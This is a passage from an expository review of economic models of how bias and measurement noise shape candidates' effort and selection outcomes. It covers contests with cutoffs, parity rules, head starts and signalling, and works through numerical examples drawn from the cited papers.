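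With large rewards, the equilibrium cutoff lies exactly at one group's dropout point. At a lower cutoff, everyone in that group would work hard and too many would clear it, while at a higher one nobody in the group would try. At the dropout point, candidates in the group are equally well off working hard or doing almost nothing, so identical candidates can choose differently, and just enough of them work hard to fill the places. In the laboratory contests of *Inequality and competitive effort* (2021), players with a disadvantage in ability similarly either gave up or matched their opponents.

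If costs are equal, the group with the noisier interviews works harder on average and gets more than its share of places. In one of the paper's illustrations, a place is worth 10, k is 1 for everyone, the groups are equally large and the selector takes a tenth of all candidates. The standard deviation of the selector's estimates is 0.1 for the noisily measured group and 1 for the other. Solving for the dropout points gives about 4.2 for the noisily measured group and 3.2 for the other. At a cutoff of 4.2, about a fifth of the noisily measured group makes an effort of 4.4 and has a 98 percent chance of a place, and nearly everyone else makes almost no effort. Members of the precisely measured group stay out because an accurate interview exposes them to bad luck, so they would need a much larger margin above the cutoff to have the same chance of a place.

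This is the opposite of what the same research group found when candidates' quality was fixed. In that case, the noisily measured group is underrepresented whenever the selector takes fewer than half the candidates. The result also differs from Lundberg and Startz's finding that the group with the noisier test invests less. The difference arises because the selector here sees the effort itself.

The result reverses if the selector ignores group membership and ranks everyone by the raw interview result, which Emelianov and colleagues argue also happens when effort is hidden. Noise then adds to the spread of a group's results instead of shifting weight onto effort. In the example with a noise variance of 3, the standard deviation for the noisily measured group rises from 0.5 to 2, while the other group's stays at 1. The noisily measured candidates now have the more uncertain results and drop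 out first. Which group tries harder therefore depends on how evaluators handle the noise as well as on which group they measure less accurately.

If costs differ, noise stops mattering once rewards are large enough. The dropout point √(2v/k) grows without limit as v rises, and noise changes it only by an amount that becomes small in comparison. The lower-cost group therefore keeps working at cutoffs where the other group drops out. If the lower-cost group is large enough to fill all the places, the other group gets almost none. If it is not, all its members work and get in, and the other group competes for the remaining places. For example, if the lower-cost group is half of all candidates and the selector takes 60 percent of candidates, a fifth of the other group gets in, which gives a representation ratio of 0.2.

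The model has no evaluator bias, because a Bayesian selector would correct for it. The paper does not make this connection, but a bias that candidates expect works much like a higher cost of effort. If the selector counts each unit of effort as only β units, reaching a score of x takes an effort of x/β and costs kx²/(2β²), which is the same as replacing k with k/β². A β of 0.9 therefore acts like a cost coefficient 23 percent higher. With very large rewards, that is enough to shut a group out if the other group can fill the places. In the paper's simulations, rewards of 100 and 1,000 already give results close to this extreme, while at smaller rewards the disadvantaged group keeps some places.

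### When it is worth little

When the reward v is below about 4.1 times k times the variance of the selector's estimates for both groups, each group has a single best effort, which changes smoothly with the cutoff instead of dropping suddenly. If the selector also takes few enough candidates, the noisily measured group is underrepresented, as in the models with fixed quality. Nobody works very hard, so most winners are people whose estimates came out unusually high, and the more precisely measured group has more of them because its estimates are more spread out.

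When a place is worth 1, k is 1 for everybody, the groups are equally large, and the standard deviations are 0.6 and 1, the paper's formulas give the noisily measured group less than half the places if the selection rate is below 29 percent. But its members work less than the other group only if the rate is below 16 percent or above 84 percent. At a selection rate of 20 percent, they work harder and still win fewer places. A group's low representation therefore doesn't show that its members made less effort, even when costs are equal and the selector is unbiased.

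These results all describe equilibrium, which candidates may not reach. Emelianov and colleagues simulated a sequence of years in which each cohort responds only to the previous year's cutoff. With large rewards, effort rose year by year until one group gave up, then the other group competed alone until it gave up as well, and the cycle began again. Average effort over the cycle was higher than in equilibrium. When candidates responded to the whole history of cutoffs, average effort converged to the equilibrium. If applicants react strongly to last year's results, a group's effort could therefore swing widely without any change in bias.

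### Parity as a way to raise quality

Under demographic parity, the groups compete separately, each for its own share c of places. With large rewards, the previously underrepresented group always works more on average than it would without parity. The cutoff within each group moves to that group's own dropout point, so the ratio of the groups' average efforts is √(k₁/k₂), where k₁ is the lower cost coefficient and k₂ the higher.

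Parity can make the selected candidates better or worse, depending on the size of the lower-cost group. Suppose a place is worth 50 and the cost coefficients are 1 and 4, so the dropout points are roughly 10 and 5.

If the groups are equally large and the selector takes a tenth of all candidates, everyone selected without parity comes from the lower-cost group and has an effort of 10. With parity, half of those selected have an effort of 10 and half have an effort of 5, so average quality falls to 7.5. This loss is the usual objection to parity rules, but if the lower-cost group is the majority, quality without parity is never more than twice the quality with it, however unequal the costs.

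Now suppose the lower-cost group makes up only a tenth of candidates and the selector takes a fifth. Without parity, every member of that group gets in with an effort of only 5, because the candidates competing for the remaining places will not work harder than that. With parity, only a fifth of the group can get in, and competition among its members raises the effort of those who do to 10. The other nine tenths of selected candidates still have an effort of 5, so the average among everyone selected rises from 5 to 5.5. But the average across the whole lower-cost group falls from 5 to 2, because four fifths of its members give up. Parity would therefore appear to have damaged incentives in a study that looked only at group averages.

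The gain occurs only if the groups' costs differ and the selection rate exceeds the lower-cost group's share of candidates. A college that admits one applicant in ten would meet the second condition only if the lower-cost group made up less than a tenth of its applicants. Less selective institutions could meet it more easily.

### The cutoff as a price

Candidates in the same group all value a place equally in Emelianov and colleagues' model, but differ in how much they value it in Celis and colleagues' model. There, values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in one group and between 0 and ρ in the other, which makes up a share α of all candidates. Each unit of effort reduces a candidate's payoff by one unit, scores contain no noise, and the institution selects the share c of candidates with the highest scores. In the simplest version, everyone starts with the same ability.

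When the number of candidates is very large, the equilibrium is simple. There is one number t such that everyone who values the place at t or more makes an effort of exactly t, and everyone else makes none. The cutoff works like a price. Nobody who values the place at less than t would pay it, and nobody has a reason to pay more. If the price were lower, more people would be willing to pay it than there are places, and they would outbid each other. So t has to be the level at which exactly the share c of candidates are willing to pay:

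(1 − α) × t + α × t/ρ = 1 − c.

The left-hand side is the share of candidates who stay out. This share is t in the first group and t/ρ in the second, because values in the second group only go up to ρ.

Successful members of both groups must make the same effort, t, even though one group wants the place less, because the institution compares scores without regard to group. If successful members of the first group made a higher effort, t₁, than those of the second group, t₂, any of them could cut their effort to just above t₂ and still beat the whole second group. The same argument rules out the reverse. A lower ρ therefore changes how many people in a group make this effort, but not how much effort each of them makes.

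This result depends on having many candidates. Celis and colleagues also solve a contest between two candidates for one place. When ρ is 0.5, a candidate who values the place at 0.4 makes an effort of 0.084 if they are from the first group and 0.171 if they are from the second. A candidate from the second group expects a rival who may want the place very much, unlike the rival a candidate from the first group expects. In their simulations, this kind of extra effort by the second group appeared with 20 and 200 candidates but disappeared with 600 or more.

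### A small gap in value, a large gap in places

Solving the equation gives

t = ρ(1 − c) / (ρ − αρ + α),

and the representation ratio is

1 − (1 − c)(1 − ρ) / (α − αρ + cρ).

With two equally large groups, a selection rate of 0.1 and a ρ of 0.9, t is 0.853. The institution selects 14.7 percent of the first group and 5.3 percent of the second, a representation ratio of 0.357. A 10 percent difference in the value of a place therefore makes the second group's chance of selection nearly two thirds lower than the first's. The gap is this large because selective institutions draw on the top end of the range, where a small shift removes most of the people. Even the strongest candidates in the second group benefit less, because those who get in exert the same effort for a place they value less. The average gain from the contest, net of effort, is only 11 percent as large in the second group as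 in the first.

If ρ falls below 1 − c/(1 − α), which is 0.8 in this example, the effort needed to win a place exceeds the highest value anyone in the second group puts on one, so nobody from that group competes and the ratio is zero. The gap in value also lowers the merit of the people the institution selects, from 0.9 with no gap to 0.853 at a ρ of 0.9 and 0.8 at a ρ of 0.8 or below.

The sharpness of the collapse depends on the assumption that values are spread evenly up to a firm limit. When Celis and colleagues gave both groups bell-shaped values between 0 and 1, the ratio fell steeply but never reached exactly zero. They also solved for the cutoff when values follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few people want the place far more than the rest. The ratio is then ρ², or 0.81 for a ρ of 0.9, at any selection rate low enough to put the cutoff above the first group's minimum value.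 The same 10 percent gap in value can therefore mean a ratio of 0.36 or 0.81, depending on how strongly the keenest candidates differ from everyone else, so the direction of the effect is a much safer conclusion than its size.

### Reading the cause from selection rates

Celis and colleagues calibrated the model to the JEE Advanced results, in which the representation ratio was 0.671, women made up 22.8 percent of candidates, and 26.8 percent of all candidates qualified. If values are uniformly distributed, these figures imply a ρ of about 0.882. They interpret this to mean that women value qualifying roughly 88 percent as much as men do.

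The value of ρ depends on the assumed distribution. Under the Pareto distribution, the same ratio would imply a ρ of 0.82, the square root of 0.671. More seriously, the calibration attributes the whole gap to perceived value. The calculation below, which is not in the paper, tests whether evaluator bias could produce the same data.

Suppose that women and men value the place equally but evaluators multiply women's scores by β. A man needs an effort of t to reach the cutoff, and a woman needs t/β. She competes only if she values the place at t/β or more, so the share of women who stay out is t/β. The equation for the cutoff becomes

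(1 − α) × t + α × t/β = 1 − c.

This is the equation from before with β in place of ρ. If β equals ρ, the cutoff is the same and so is each group's selection rate. The match does not depend on the uniform distribution. For any distribution, the share of women who stay out is the share of men who value the place at less than t/ρ in one case and t/β in the other. A β of 0.882 therefore fits the JEE figures exactly as well as a ρ of 0.882. (So would women having a cost of effort 13 percent higher than men's, because dividing a candidate's payoff by her cost turns a higher cost into a lower value.)

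The effort of the women who qualify depends on the cause. If the cause is a lower perceived value, they make the same effort as the men, t, which is 0.71 in the calibration. If the cause is bias, their effort is t/β, or 0.81, and they are better prepared than the men who qualify. Researchers cannot distinguish the two causes from selection rates alone, but they might be able to with a fair measure of how selected men and women later perform.

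A false belief about bias also produces the same selection rates. In the example with equal groups and a selection rate of 0.1, the second group might believe that β is 0.9 even though scoring is unbiased and values for the place have the same distribution in both groups. Its members would then think they need an effort of t/0.9, and those who value the place at less than that would stay out. The cutoff is again 0.853, and the ratio of selection rates is again 0.357.

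| Why the second group falls behind | Selection rates | Effort of its successful candidates | Score they receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The place is worth 10% less to them | 14.7% and 5.3% | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| Evaluators scale their scores by 0.9, and they know it | 14.7% and 5.3% | 0.947 | 0.853 |
| They believe evaluators scale their scores by 0.9, but there is no bias | 14.7% and 5.3% | 0.947 | 0.947 |

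Without the false belief, the institution would have selected 10 percent of each group with a cutoff of 0.9. The belief nearly halves the second group's chances and gives the first group more places for less preparation. It would also be slow to change. Successful members of the second group score well above the cutoff and could work out that they had prepared more than necessary, but the people whom the belief discouraged never get a score.

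An institution that saw this pattern in its records might compare how far above the cutoff successful candidates from each group score. The comparison would be messier than in the table, since real scores contain noise and do not bunch at a single value. The institution would also need an unbiased measure of merit to tell the first two rows apart.

Celis and colleagues acknowledge that ρ is difficult to estimate and suggest using surveys, or data that track people's effort and outcomes over time. Such data would also help estimate β if the surveys included separate questions about what a place is worth to candidates and how fairly they expect evaluators to score them.

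### More places, better places or separate places

The paper compares two main ways to raise the representation ratio. One is to raise ρ, for instance through mentoring, financial aid, flexible work or affordable childcare. The other is to offer more places. In the JEE calibration, raising the ratio from 0.67 to 0.8 would require increasing ρ from 0.88 to 0.93 or increasing the share of candidates who qualify from 27 to 38 percent. Offering more places lowers the cutoff and therefore the merit of those selected.

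To compare the two, Celis and colleagues set the cost of raising ρ at 5 times the increase to the power 1.1, and added any loss of merit. Offering more places then costs less for target ratios up to 0.92, and raising ρ costs less above that. With equal groups and a selection rate of 0.1, the switch comes at 0.87. The factor of 5 is an assumption, so the existence of a switch deserves more weight than its exact location.

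The uncertainty about the cause of the gap matters more for choosing a remedy than it did for the calibration. More places would raise the ratio by the same amount whether the gap came from ρ, from β or from a false belief in β, because the equation for the cutoff is the same in all three cases. Mentoring or childcare would address biased scoring or a false belief only indirectly. Biased scoring needs better evaluators, and a false belief needs evidence that the scoring is fair.

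A third option is to fill a share c of places from each group separately, which makes the ratio 1 by construction. In the example with a ρ of 0.9, the first group then competes at a cutoff of 0.9 and the second at 0.81. The average merit of those selected is 0.855, compared with 0.853 in the common contest. With uniform values and equal groups, separate contests raise average merit as long as ρ is above about 0.78, because the extra effort from the first group outweighs the lower cutoff for the second. When ρ is well below that, the common contest gives higher average merit, because the second group would not compete in it.

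If the cause is an actual bias of 0.9, separate places do even better. Candidates in the second group compete only with others whose scores are subject to the same bias, so it no longer affects who wins. Both groups compete at a true effort of 0.9, compared with an average of 0.878 among the selected candidates in the common contest. These predictions assume fully rational candidates and one kind of merit, and economists have been able to use real quotas to check whether candidates respond this way.

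### Head starts and handicaps

An institution can also keep one contest and change how it counts the scores. A *head start* adds a fixed number of points to a candidate's score, while a *handicap* or a proportional bonus multiplies it. *Heterogeneity, Leveling the Playing Field, and Affirmative Action in Contests* (Chowdhury, Esteve-González and Mukherjee, 2020) gives examples from sport, where strong golfers play with a handicap and favorite horses carry extra weight. It also describes Mealem and Nitzan's classification of policies into those that change what the prize is worth to a player, those that add to a player's effort and those that multiply it. The first kind acts on ρ. The third can cancel evaluator bias, since a bonus of 1/β exactly undoes a bias of β.

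In the threshold model, it makes little difference whether the second group's advantage is added or multiplied. When ρ is 0.9, a head start of 0.09 and a bonus of 11 percent each give the second group the same selection rate as the first, and both lead to the same efforts as separate places for each group.

Contests among a few people are different because each candidate's effort directly affects the others. In a common version, which works like a lottery, a candidate's chance of winning is her share of the total weighted effort. If two candidates compete for a prize worth 100 and the evaluator counts both fairly, each makes an effort of 25. If the evaluator counts one candidate's effort at half its worth, both reduce their effort to 22. *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests* explains that the disadvantaged candidate's effort does less to raise her chance, while her rival can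 keep the same chance with less work. Bias against one candidate therefore reduces her rival's effort too. However, a β of 0.9 has almost no effect on effort in this contest and leaves the disadvantaged candidate with a 47 percent chance of winning. In the large contest without noise, the same β reduced the second group's relative chance of selection by about two thirds. A moderate bias discourages candidates less when selection depends more on luck.

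Removing an asymmetry between two players should therefore make both work harder. This is the main two-player finding of *Affirmative action in contest games* (Franke, 2012), which compares equal treatment with a policy that neutralizes the disadvantage of players who may have suffered past discrimination. The working-paper version, *Does affirmative action reduce effort incentives?*, concludes that the often criticized trade-off between affirmative action and total effort does not exist with two players.

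With more players, the trade-off can return. According to *Affirmative action in contest games*, affirmative action may bring in additional weak players whose participation reduces the effort of the others. For example, suppose three candidates compete in a lottery contest for a prize of 100. Two have an effort cost of 1 per unit and the third has a cost of 5. Under equal treatment, the third stays out and the other two each make an effort of 25. If the organizer multiplies the third candidate's effort by 5 to cancel the disadvantage, all three compete on equal terms. The first two then reduce their effort to about 22 each, because each has only a one-in-three chance of winning, and the third makes an effort of about 4. Total effort falls slightly, from 50 to about 49.

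Whether that is a loss depends on the organizer's aims. Chowdhury and colleagues note that most contest models assume the designer wants to maximize total effort, whereas a recruiter wants the best candidate. A college might also value the third candidate's decision to compete. In *Affirmative action through extra prizes*, Dahm and Esteve-González (2018) study a policy aimed directly at participation. The organizer sets aside part of the main prize as an extra prize that only disadvantaged players can win, and those players can still win the main prize too. Dahm and Esteve-González find that this is a powerful way to get disadvantaged players to take part, and that it can also raise total effort when the disadvantage is of intermediate size.

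The size of the head start relative to the disadvantage also matters. *Asymmetric Tournaments, Equal Opportunity Laws, and Affirmative Action* (Schotter and Weigelt, 1992) is an early laboratory test in which some participants had a higher cost of effort than others. Affirmative action always benefited the disadvantaged participants. It significantly increased effort, and therefore the organizer's profits, when their cost disadvantage was severe, but reduced both when the disadvantage was slight. Equal opportunity laws, by contrast, raised everyone's effort.

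A two-player contest with noisy scores can produce this pattern. Suppose the prize is worth 4, effort e has a disutility of ke²/2, and the difference in the players' luck has a standard deviation of 1. The stronger player has a k of 1. If the weaker player's k is 2, their efforts are 1.29 and 0.65. A head start of 0.8 points for the weaker player makes the contest almost exactly even, and efforts rise to 1.60 and 0.80. If the weaker player's k is only 1.2, the contest is already close, with efforts of 1.54 and 1.29. The same head start then gives the weaker player a 72 percent chance of winning, and efforts fall to 1.35 and 1.13. As with Lena's cutoff, extra work raises the chance of winning most when the outcome is in doubt, so a head start raises effort until the contest is even and lowers it beyond that point.

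## Signalling models: extra credentials, hidden identity and noisy evaluation

Effort in a contest helps a candidate by raising her score, but a signal, such as a further degree or a tailored cover letter, can help her without improving her. The signal's value depends on how well evaluators can judge her without it, and that can differ between groups even if no evaluator intends it to.

### A credential that only the able find worth buying

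Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered workers who produce either 1 or 2 and whom employers cannot tell apart before hiring. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, counting time and tedium as well as money. Education does not make either group more productive. Suppose employers believe that anyone with at least y* units of education produces 2 and everyone else produces 1, and pay accordingly. Then nobody has a reason to choose any amount other than zero or y*.

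A less productive worker nets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, so she chooses not to get it if y* is above 1. A more productive worker nets 2 − y*/2 with education, so she gets it if y* is below 2. Any standard y* between 1 and 2 therefore confirms employers' belief that educated workers are more productive. The credential works only because it costs more productive workers less, since if it cost everyone the same, both kinds of worker would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

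Every standard in this range sorts the workers equally well, so a higher one only wastes more. Signalling can even leave everyone worse off. If the two kinds of worker were equally common and education did not exist, employers would pay everybody 1.5. With education, the more productive workers keep less than 1.5 and the others get 1.

Spence then let employers see whether an applicant is a man or a woman. Men and women have the same abilities and education costs, yet employers might require 1.1 units of education from men and 1.9 from women. Employers' experience confirms both standards, because a man's choice affects only what they learn about men. After education costs, a productive man is left with 1.45 and a productive woman with 1.05. Able members of the disadvantaged group are therefore more educated, unlike in Coate and Loury's trap, where the disadvantaged group is less qualified.

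Spence's model has no evaluator bias, but his numerical example can be adapted to show its effect. Suppose employers count each unit of one group's education as only 0.8 of a unit. If the standard is 1.2 units, able members of that group get 1.5 units to meet it, which is compensating effort. If the standard is 1.7, they would need 2.125 units, at a cost of 1.06 for a raise of 1, so they get none. Employers then never meet an educated member of the group who could prove their discount wrong. Spence noted this danger for any belief that drives a group out of a market.

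### Why a group that employers read poorly buys more schooling

Lundberg and Startz predicted that the group with the noisier test invests less, because employers notice less of any improvement. Their argument concerns investments that employers cannot see. In *Education and Labor-Market Discrimination* (2009, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2011), Lang and Manove showed that the prediction reverses for diplomas, which employers can easily see.

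In their model, an employer sees a worker's education exactly and her productivity with some error. The employer gives a weight of λ to the direct reading and 1 − λ to what her education implies about her, so λ plays the same role as the weight on the test score in Phelps's account. The only cost of staying in school is lost earnings. Each worker therefore stays until

direct return to another year + (1 − λ) × return from appearing abler = interest rate.

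When employers evaluate members of a group inaccurately, λ is low, so the second term has more weight and members of the group stay in school longer.

Lang and Manove illustrate this with a case in which a person of ability a gains from exactly a years of education and nothing from further years. With their interest rate of 1/16 and a lowest ability of 1, their formula implies that a worker of ability 10 takes 10 years of education in the well-read group, where λ is 0.8, and 12 years in the poorly read group, where λ is 0.7. The last two years add nothing to her productivity, so employers pay the two workers the same on average. But workers with 12 years of education in the well-read group have an ability of 12, so at equal education the poorly read group earns about a sixth less. The two extra years also cost the worker in the poorly read group about 12 percent of the present value of her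 lifetime earnings.

To explain why employers might judge Black Americans less accurately, Lang and Manove point to weaker job networks, differences in speech and listening cues that can cause misunderstanding, and evidence that the labor market is slower to reward cognitive skill in Black workers. They assume that this gap in accuracy disappears among the highly educated. The model then predicts extra schooling for Black workers of middling ability and none for the most able. It also predicts none for the least able, because they have nobody below them to distinguish themselves from.

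They tested this on Americans born between 1957 and 1964 who took the Armed Forces Qualification Test (AFQT), a test of cognitive skills, in 1980. Black respondents finished with about three quarters of a year less education than white respondents. But at the same test score, Black men had 1.17 years more education than white men, and Black women had 1.30 years more than white women. Among men, this lead was largest, at about 1.3 years, for scores slightly below the average. It disappeared near two standard deviations below the average and about 1.6 above it. In one of the analyses, Black women kept a lead even at high scores, which the model does not predict.

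Poor schools could produce the same pattern, because Black students who learned less per year would need more years to reach a given score. Controlling for school resources, student composition and family background left the gaps at 1.16 and 1.32 years. Among people born in 1962 or later, few of whom had left school when they took the test, the gaps were 0.98 and 1.29. Affirmative action in admissions is also an unlikely cause, since it would add education mainly at the high scores where the men's gap disappears.

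The extra schooling affects estimates of pay discrimination. Black men earned about 30 percent less than white men after controlling for age alone. The gap was about 9 percent after also controlling for the test score, which some economists had read as a sign that the labor market itself discriminates little. It rose to about 14 percent when Lang and Manove added education as a control. In their example, if the market pays Black workers as if they had one year less education, they will get about one year more. Their pay will then match that of whites with the same ability, and the penalty will show up only when comparing equally educated people.

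The model predicts that if the extra years of schooling are at all productive, Black men of middling ability should earn more than white men with the same score, but they earned less. Education might be a pure signal at the margin, but Lang and Manove consider that extreme. They think it more plausible that Black workers also invest less in skills that employers cannot see, or that employers screen them out before looking closely. The data contain no measure of what students expected from employers, so the schooling gap is consistent with compensating effort but does not prove it.

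### Signals that peers also see

Lang and Manove started from test scores and did not try to explain what students did before the test. Austen-Smith and Fryer (2005), in *An Economic Analysis of "Acting White"*, offer a reason why some students might have studied less by then. The title refers to an accusation that Black students who work hard reportedly hear from classmates.

In the model, a student has an economic ability, θ, and a social type, which measures how much she enjoys time with her peers and how loyal a group member she would be. Others can't observe either. She divides her time between education and leisure, and leisure is worth more to her if the group accepts her. The group wants members it can rely on and doesn't object to education or high pay. It knows that people who value its company are more willing to give up study time. Peers therefore see little schooling as a sign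 of loyalty, while employers see it as a sign of low ability.

Suppose a student's leisure is worth 1 per unit of time alone and 2 as a member of the group, and her wage is θ times the share of her time she spends on education. Spending half her time on education also lowers her payoff by a further 0.5, though in the full model this loss is smaller for students with higher ability. If she does this outside the group, she gets 0.5 from leisure and θ/2 in wages, minus the 0.5 loss, for a total of θ/2. As a member who doesn't study she gets 2, so she leaves the group if θ is above 4.

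In equilibrium, the most able students choose their education to impress employers, while less able students who value the group cut back their education, most of them to the same low level. Students who place little value on the group invest as if it did not exist. The effect requires peers to be uncertain about loyalty and employers to be uncertain about ability, because otherwise education would signal only one of the two. In the example, a 25% rise in wages lowers the ability at which students leave the group from 4 to 3.2, but in the full model those who stay may study even less.

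The evidence for the premise is disputed. Austen-Smith and Fryer report that an early study by Cook and Ludwig found high-achieving Black tenth graders no less popular than low achievers. They prefer Fryer and Torelli's analysis of two national surveys, which compares how popularity changes with grades among Black and white students. The relationship was less favorable for Black students, especially in public schools and in schools where fewer than a fifth of students were Black, but this difference did not appear in private schools. Fryer and Torelli estimated that it could account for about 10 percent of the Black–white gap in test scores. That figure rests on a correlation, and popularity may differ for reasons unrelated to effort.

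### More precise scoring

In Lang and Manove's model, employers observe the credential perfectly and everything else with noise. *Pitfall of Precision in Noisy Signaling* (Si and Zhou, 2026) studies the case where evaluators also observe the signal itself with noise, as when a test score depends partly on luck.

Every candidate values acceptance at 1. Each unit of effort reduces the payoff of a candidate of type θ by 1/θ, so preparing is easier for higher types. A candidate's score is her effort plus noise. Effort is only test preparation and does not raise her type. The institution gains from accepting candidates whose type is above some bar and loses from accepting the rest. It has no fixed number of places and sets its standard after seeing the scores.

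As in the contests with noisy scores, candidates either prepare enough to clear the standard comfortably or do nothing. There is always an equilibrium in which nobody prepares and the institution rejects everyone. If scoring is precise enough, there is also one in which every qualified candidate prepares, along with some unqualified ones. Greater precision then helps directly, because fewer unprepared candidates pass by luck and fewer prepared ones fail by bad luck. But it also makes preparation less risky, so more unqualified candidates prepare.

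The table gives solutions to the paper's equations for one of its examples. In this example, types are spread evenly from 5 to 15, candidates above 11 are qualified, the institution gains θ − 11 from each acceptance, and the noise follows a two-sided exponential distribution.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Lowest type that prepares | Share accepted | Chance of passing without preparing | Institution's gain per applicant |
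|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 11.0 | 36% | 10% | 0.43 |
| 3.6 | 9.8 | 45% | 8% | 0.46 |
| 2.5 | 8.5 | 56% | 3% | 0.40 |
| Almost 0 | 7.8 | 72% | 0% | 0.28 |

More precise scoring helps the institution at first. Beyond a certain point it hurts, because luck no longer matters much and further precision mainly makes preparation worthwhile for more unqualified candidates. With almost no noise, 45 percent of those accepted are unqualified.

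When scoring is already precise, making it more precise leaves candidates as a whole better off, even after accounting for the effort of preparing. Candidates who do not prepare are worse off. For example, a candidate of type 8 makes no effort in any of the first three rows, and her chance of acceptance falls from 10 percent to 3 percent.

Suppose two groups have the same spread of types, but the institution scores the first with a noise of 3.6 and the second with a noise of 2.5. It accepts 45 percent of the first group and 56 percent of the second, a gap that resembles ordinary statistical discrimination against the group that is harder to measure. Yet it gains more from each applicant in the noisier group, 0.46 against 0.40, because fewer unqualified members of that group prepare. If it could invite only one person to apply, it would choose from the group it later accepts less often. Si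 and Zhou call this a reversal of discrimination. Recruitment data and acceptance data, each examined alone, would suggest opposite biases.

Precision does harm only when the institution cannot commit to a standard in advance. Once it has the scores, it wants to accept good candidates who fell a little short, and candidates who foresee this lenient standard prepare for it. If it could announce a strict standard and keep to it, only qualified candidates would prepare, and precision would always help. A fixed number of places can partly solve the problem, because the institution then has to rank candidates against each other. The result therefore fits licensing, loans or grants with flexible budgets better than it fits Lena's college with a strict limit, although Si and Zhou regard admissions quotas as soft enough for it to apply. The result is also purely theoretical and assumes that preparation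 is mostly waste. If preparation taught candidates something useful, drawing in more of them would do less harm.

### What evaluators infer from silence

Strong candidates do not always display their credentials. Feltovich, Harbaugh and To (2002), in *Too cool for school*, explain why using the example of a job interview. Applicants have low, medium or high productivity, worth 400, 700 and 900 to the employer. Medium and high applicants have good school grades, and a low applicant who falsely claimed to have them would risk getting caught. The employer will also hear from a former boss, who praises high applicants, criticizes low ones and is equally likely to praise or criticize medium ones.

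Suppose the employer believes that only medium applicants mention their grades. A medium applicant gets 700 if she mentions hers and an average of 650 if she doesn't (900 after praise, 400 after criticism), so she mentions them. A high applicant expects praise, so she gets 900 if she stays silent and only 700 if she mentions her grades. Her silence signals confidence. Feltovich and colleagues call this *countersignalling*. In their experiment, participants in a game of this kind learned to countersignal, while participants in a matched game without the outside information almost never did.

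This confidence depends on how accurate the former boss's reference is. In the paper's noisier version, the reference is wrong about high and low applicants 25 percent of the time. High applicants then expect 712.5 from silence, still more than the 700 they get by mentioning their grades. If the reference were wrong 30 percent of the time, they would expect only 690 from silence and would start mentioning their grades. So if employers read one group's references slightly less accurately, its best candidates would have to display credentials that equally good candidates from another group can leave out, and an employer who takes this as a sign of mediocrity would underrate them.

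Withholding grades usually hurts a candidate. Suppose grades are spread evenly from 50 to 100, every candidate has one, nobody can forge a transcript, and employers value a candidate by her expected grade. If everyone withheld their grades, employers would assume 75. Candidates above 75 would then disclose, the average among those still withholding would fall to 62.5, and those above 62.5 would disclose in turn. The process continues until only candidates with the lowest grade have nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this *unraveling*.

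Several things can prevent full disclosure. If disclosure costs the equivalent of 5 points, candidates below 60 stay silent and employers assume 55. If a fifth of candidates have no grade for innocent reasons and are otherwise typical, everyone below about 65 can stay silent and pass as one of them. Silence is also safer when employers don't notice that a grade is missing. If a school masks grades for all its students, they can't choose whether to disclose, so employers can't infer a low grade from a missing one.

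Hiding one's identity can unravel in the same way when evaluators are biased. Suppose two equally large groups have the same merit and evaluators multiply the second group's scores by a β of 0.8. If nobody reveals their group, a typical evaluator who cannot tell the groups apart applies an average factor of 0.9. Members of the first group can gain by revealing theirs, and once they all do, silence identifies the second group, which again bears the full penalty. If only half of the first group reveal theirs, the factor for silent candidates is about 0.87, so hiding recovers a third of the penalty. How much a candidate in the second group gains by hiding therefore depends on how many members of the first group also stay silent. A rule that conceals everyone's identity avoids this problem, provided nobody can get around it.

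Hiding identity can also hide evidence of merit. Suppose an applicant's record is worth 70 points, or 80 if she lists her presidency of a minority students' society, and evaluators draw no conclusion if she omits it. If she expects a β of 0.8, listing it would bring her only 64 points, so she leaves it out. She would list it if she expected a β above 0.875. If evaluators are in fact unbiased, omitting it loses her 10 points. Job seekers who "whiten" their résumés by removing racial cues face this trade-off.

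### When anyone can produce the signal

Spence's mechanism fails if the signal costs everyone nothing. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com before and after large language models made it easy to write a polished proposal. Employers on the site post one-off tasks, and workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. The paper uses a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job post, and click data to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

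Before the change, tailoring a proposal one standard deviation better raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by $26, when prices ranged from $30 to $250. Tailoring reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After the change, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and it no longer predicted success among the workers they hired. When workers wrote proposals with the platform's own AI tool, introduced in April 2023, they tended to spend less time on the better-tailored ones.

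These comparisons cannot separate the loss of the signal from other effects of AI, such as faster coding. Galdin and Silbert therefore used the earlier data to estimate a model in which abler workers find it easier to write a good proposal, as in Spence, and workers compete on both price and proposal. Employers would pay about $52 for an extra standard deviation of ability. The correlation between a worker's proposal and ability was 0.55, while the characteristics employers could see on the platform, such as reputation, accounted for only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

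They then removed the proposals from the model and let workers compete on price alone. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they could not win by undercutting. Average wages fell by 5 percent and workers' total gains by 4 percent. Employers gained less than 1 percent, because lower prices more than made up for weaker hires. The simulation assumes that proposals carry no information and that employers find no substitute, such as a trial task, so the estimated losses are probably closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

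These estimates compare workers by ability and do not measure bias against any group. The models above suggest effects in both directions. Free help with writing could remove a penalty on workers whose English is less fluent. But a worker who expects employers to distrust her country or name could once respond with a carefully tailored proposal, which her rivals can now produce without effort. If employers go back to judging by other visible characteristics, theories of statistical discrimination would predict more weight on group membership, even though visible characteristics on this platform were very weak predictors of ability.

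## Effort and bias when several institutions choose

Most of the models so far have a single institution. If Lena can apply to two colleges, bias at one of them hurts her less, because the other might still take her. The second college protects her less if it is biased too, or if it relies on the same test. She also has to decide whether to work toward the better college's cutoff or settle for the lower one. Economists have proved a good deal about how bias spreads through such a market when merit is fixed, but much less about what happens when candidates choose their effort.

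### A cutoff for each college

*Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) uses a simple description of stable matchings with many candidates, in which each college has a cutoff score. Each candidate attends the college she likes best among those whose cutoffs she clears. The matching is stable if the cutoffs fill the colleges' places without overfilling them. If Lena would rather be at college A than where she is, her score at A must be below its cutoff, so everyone A accepted scored higher than she did and A would not swap any of them for her.

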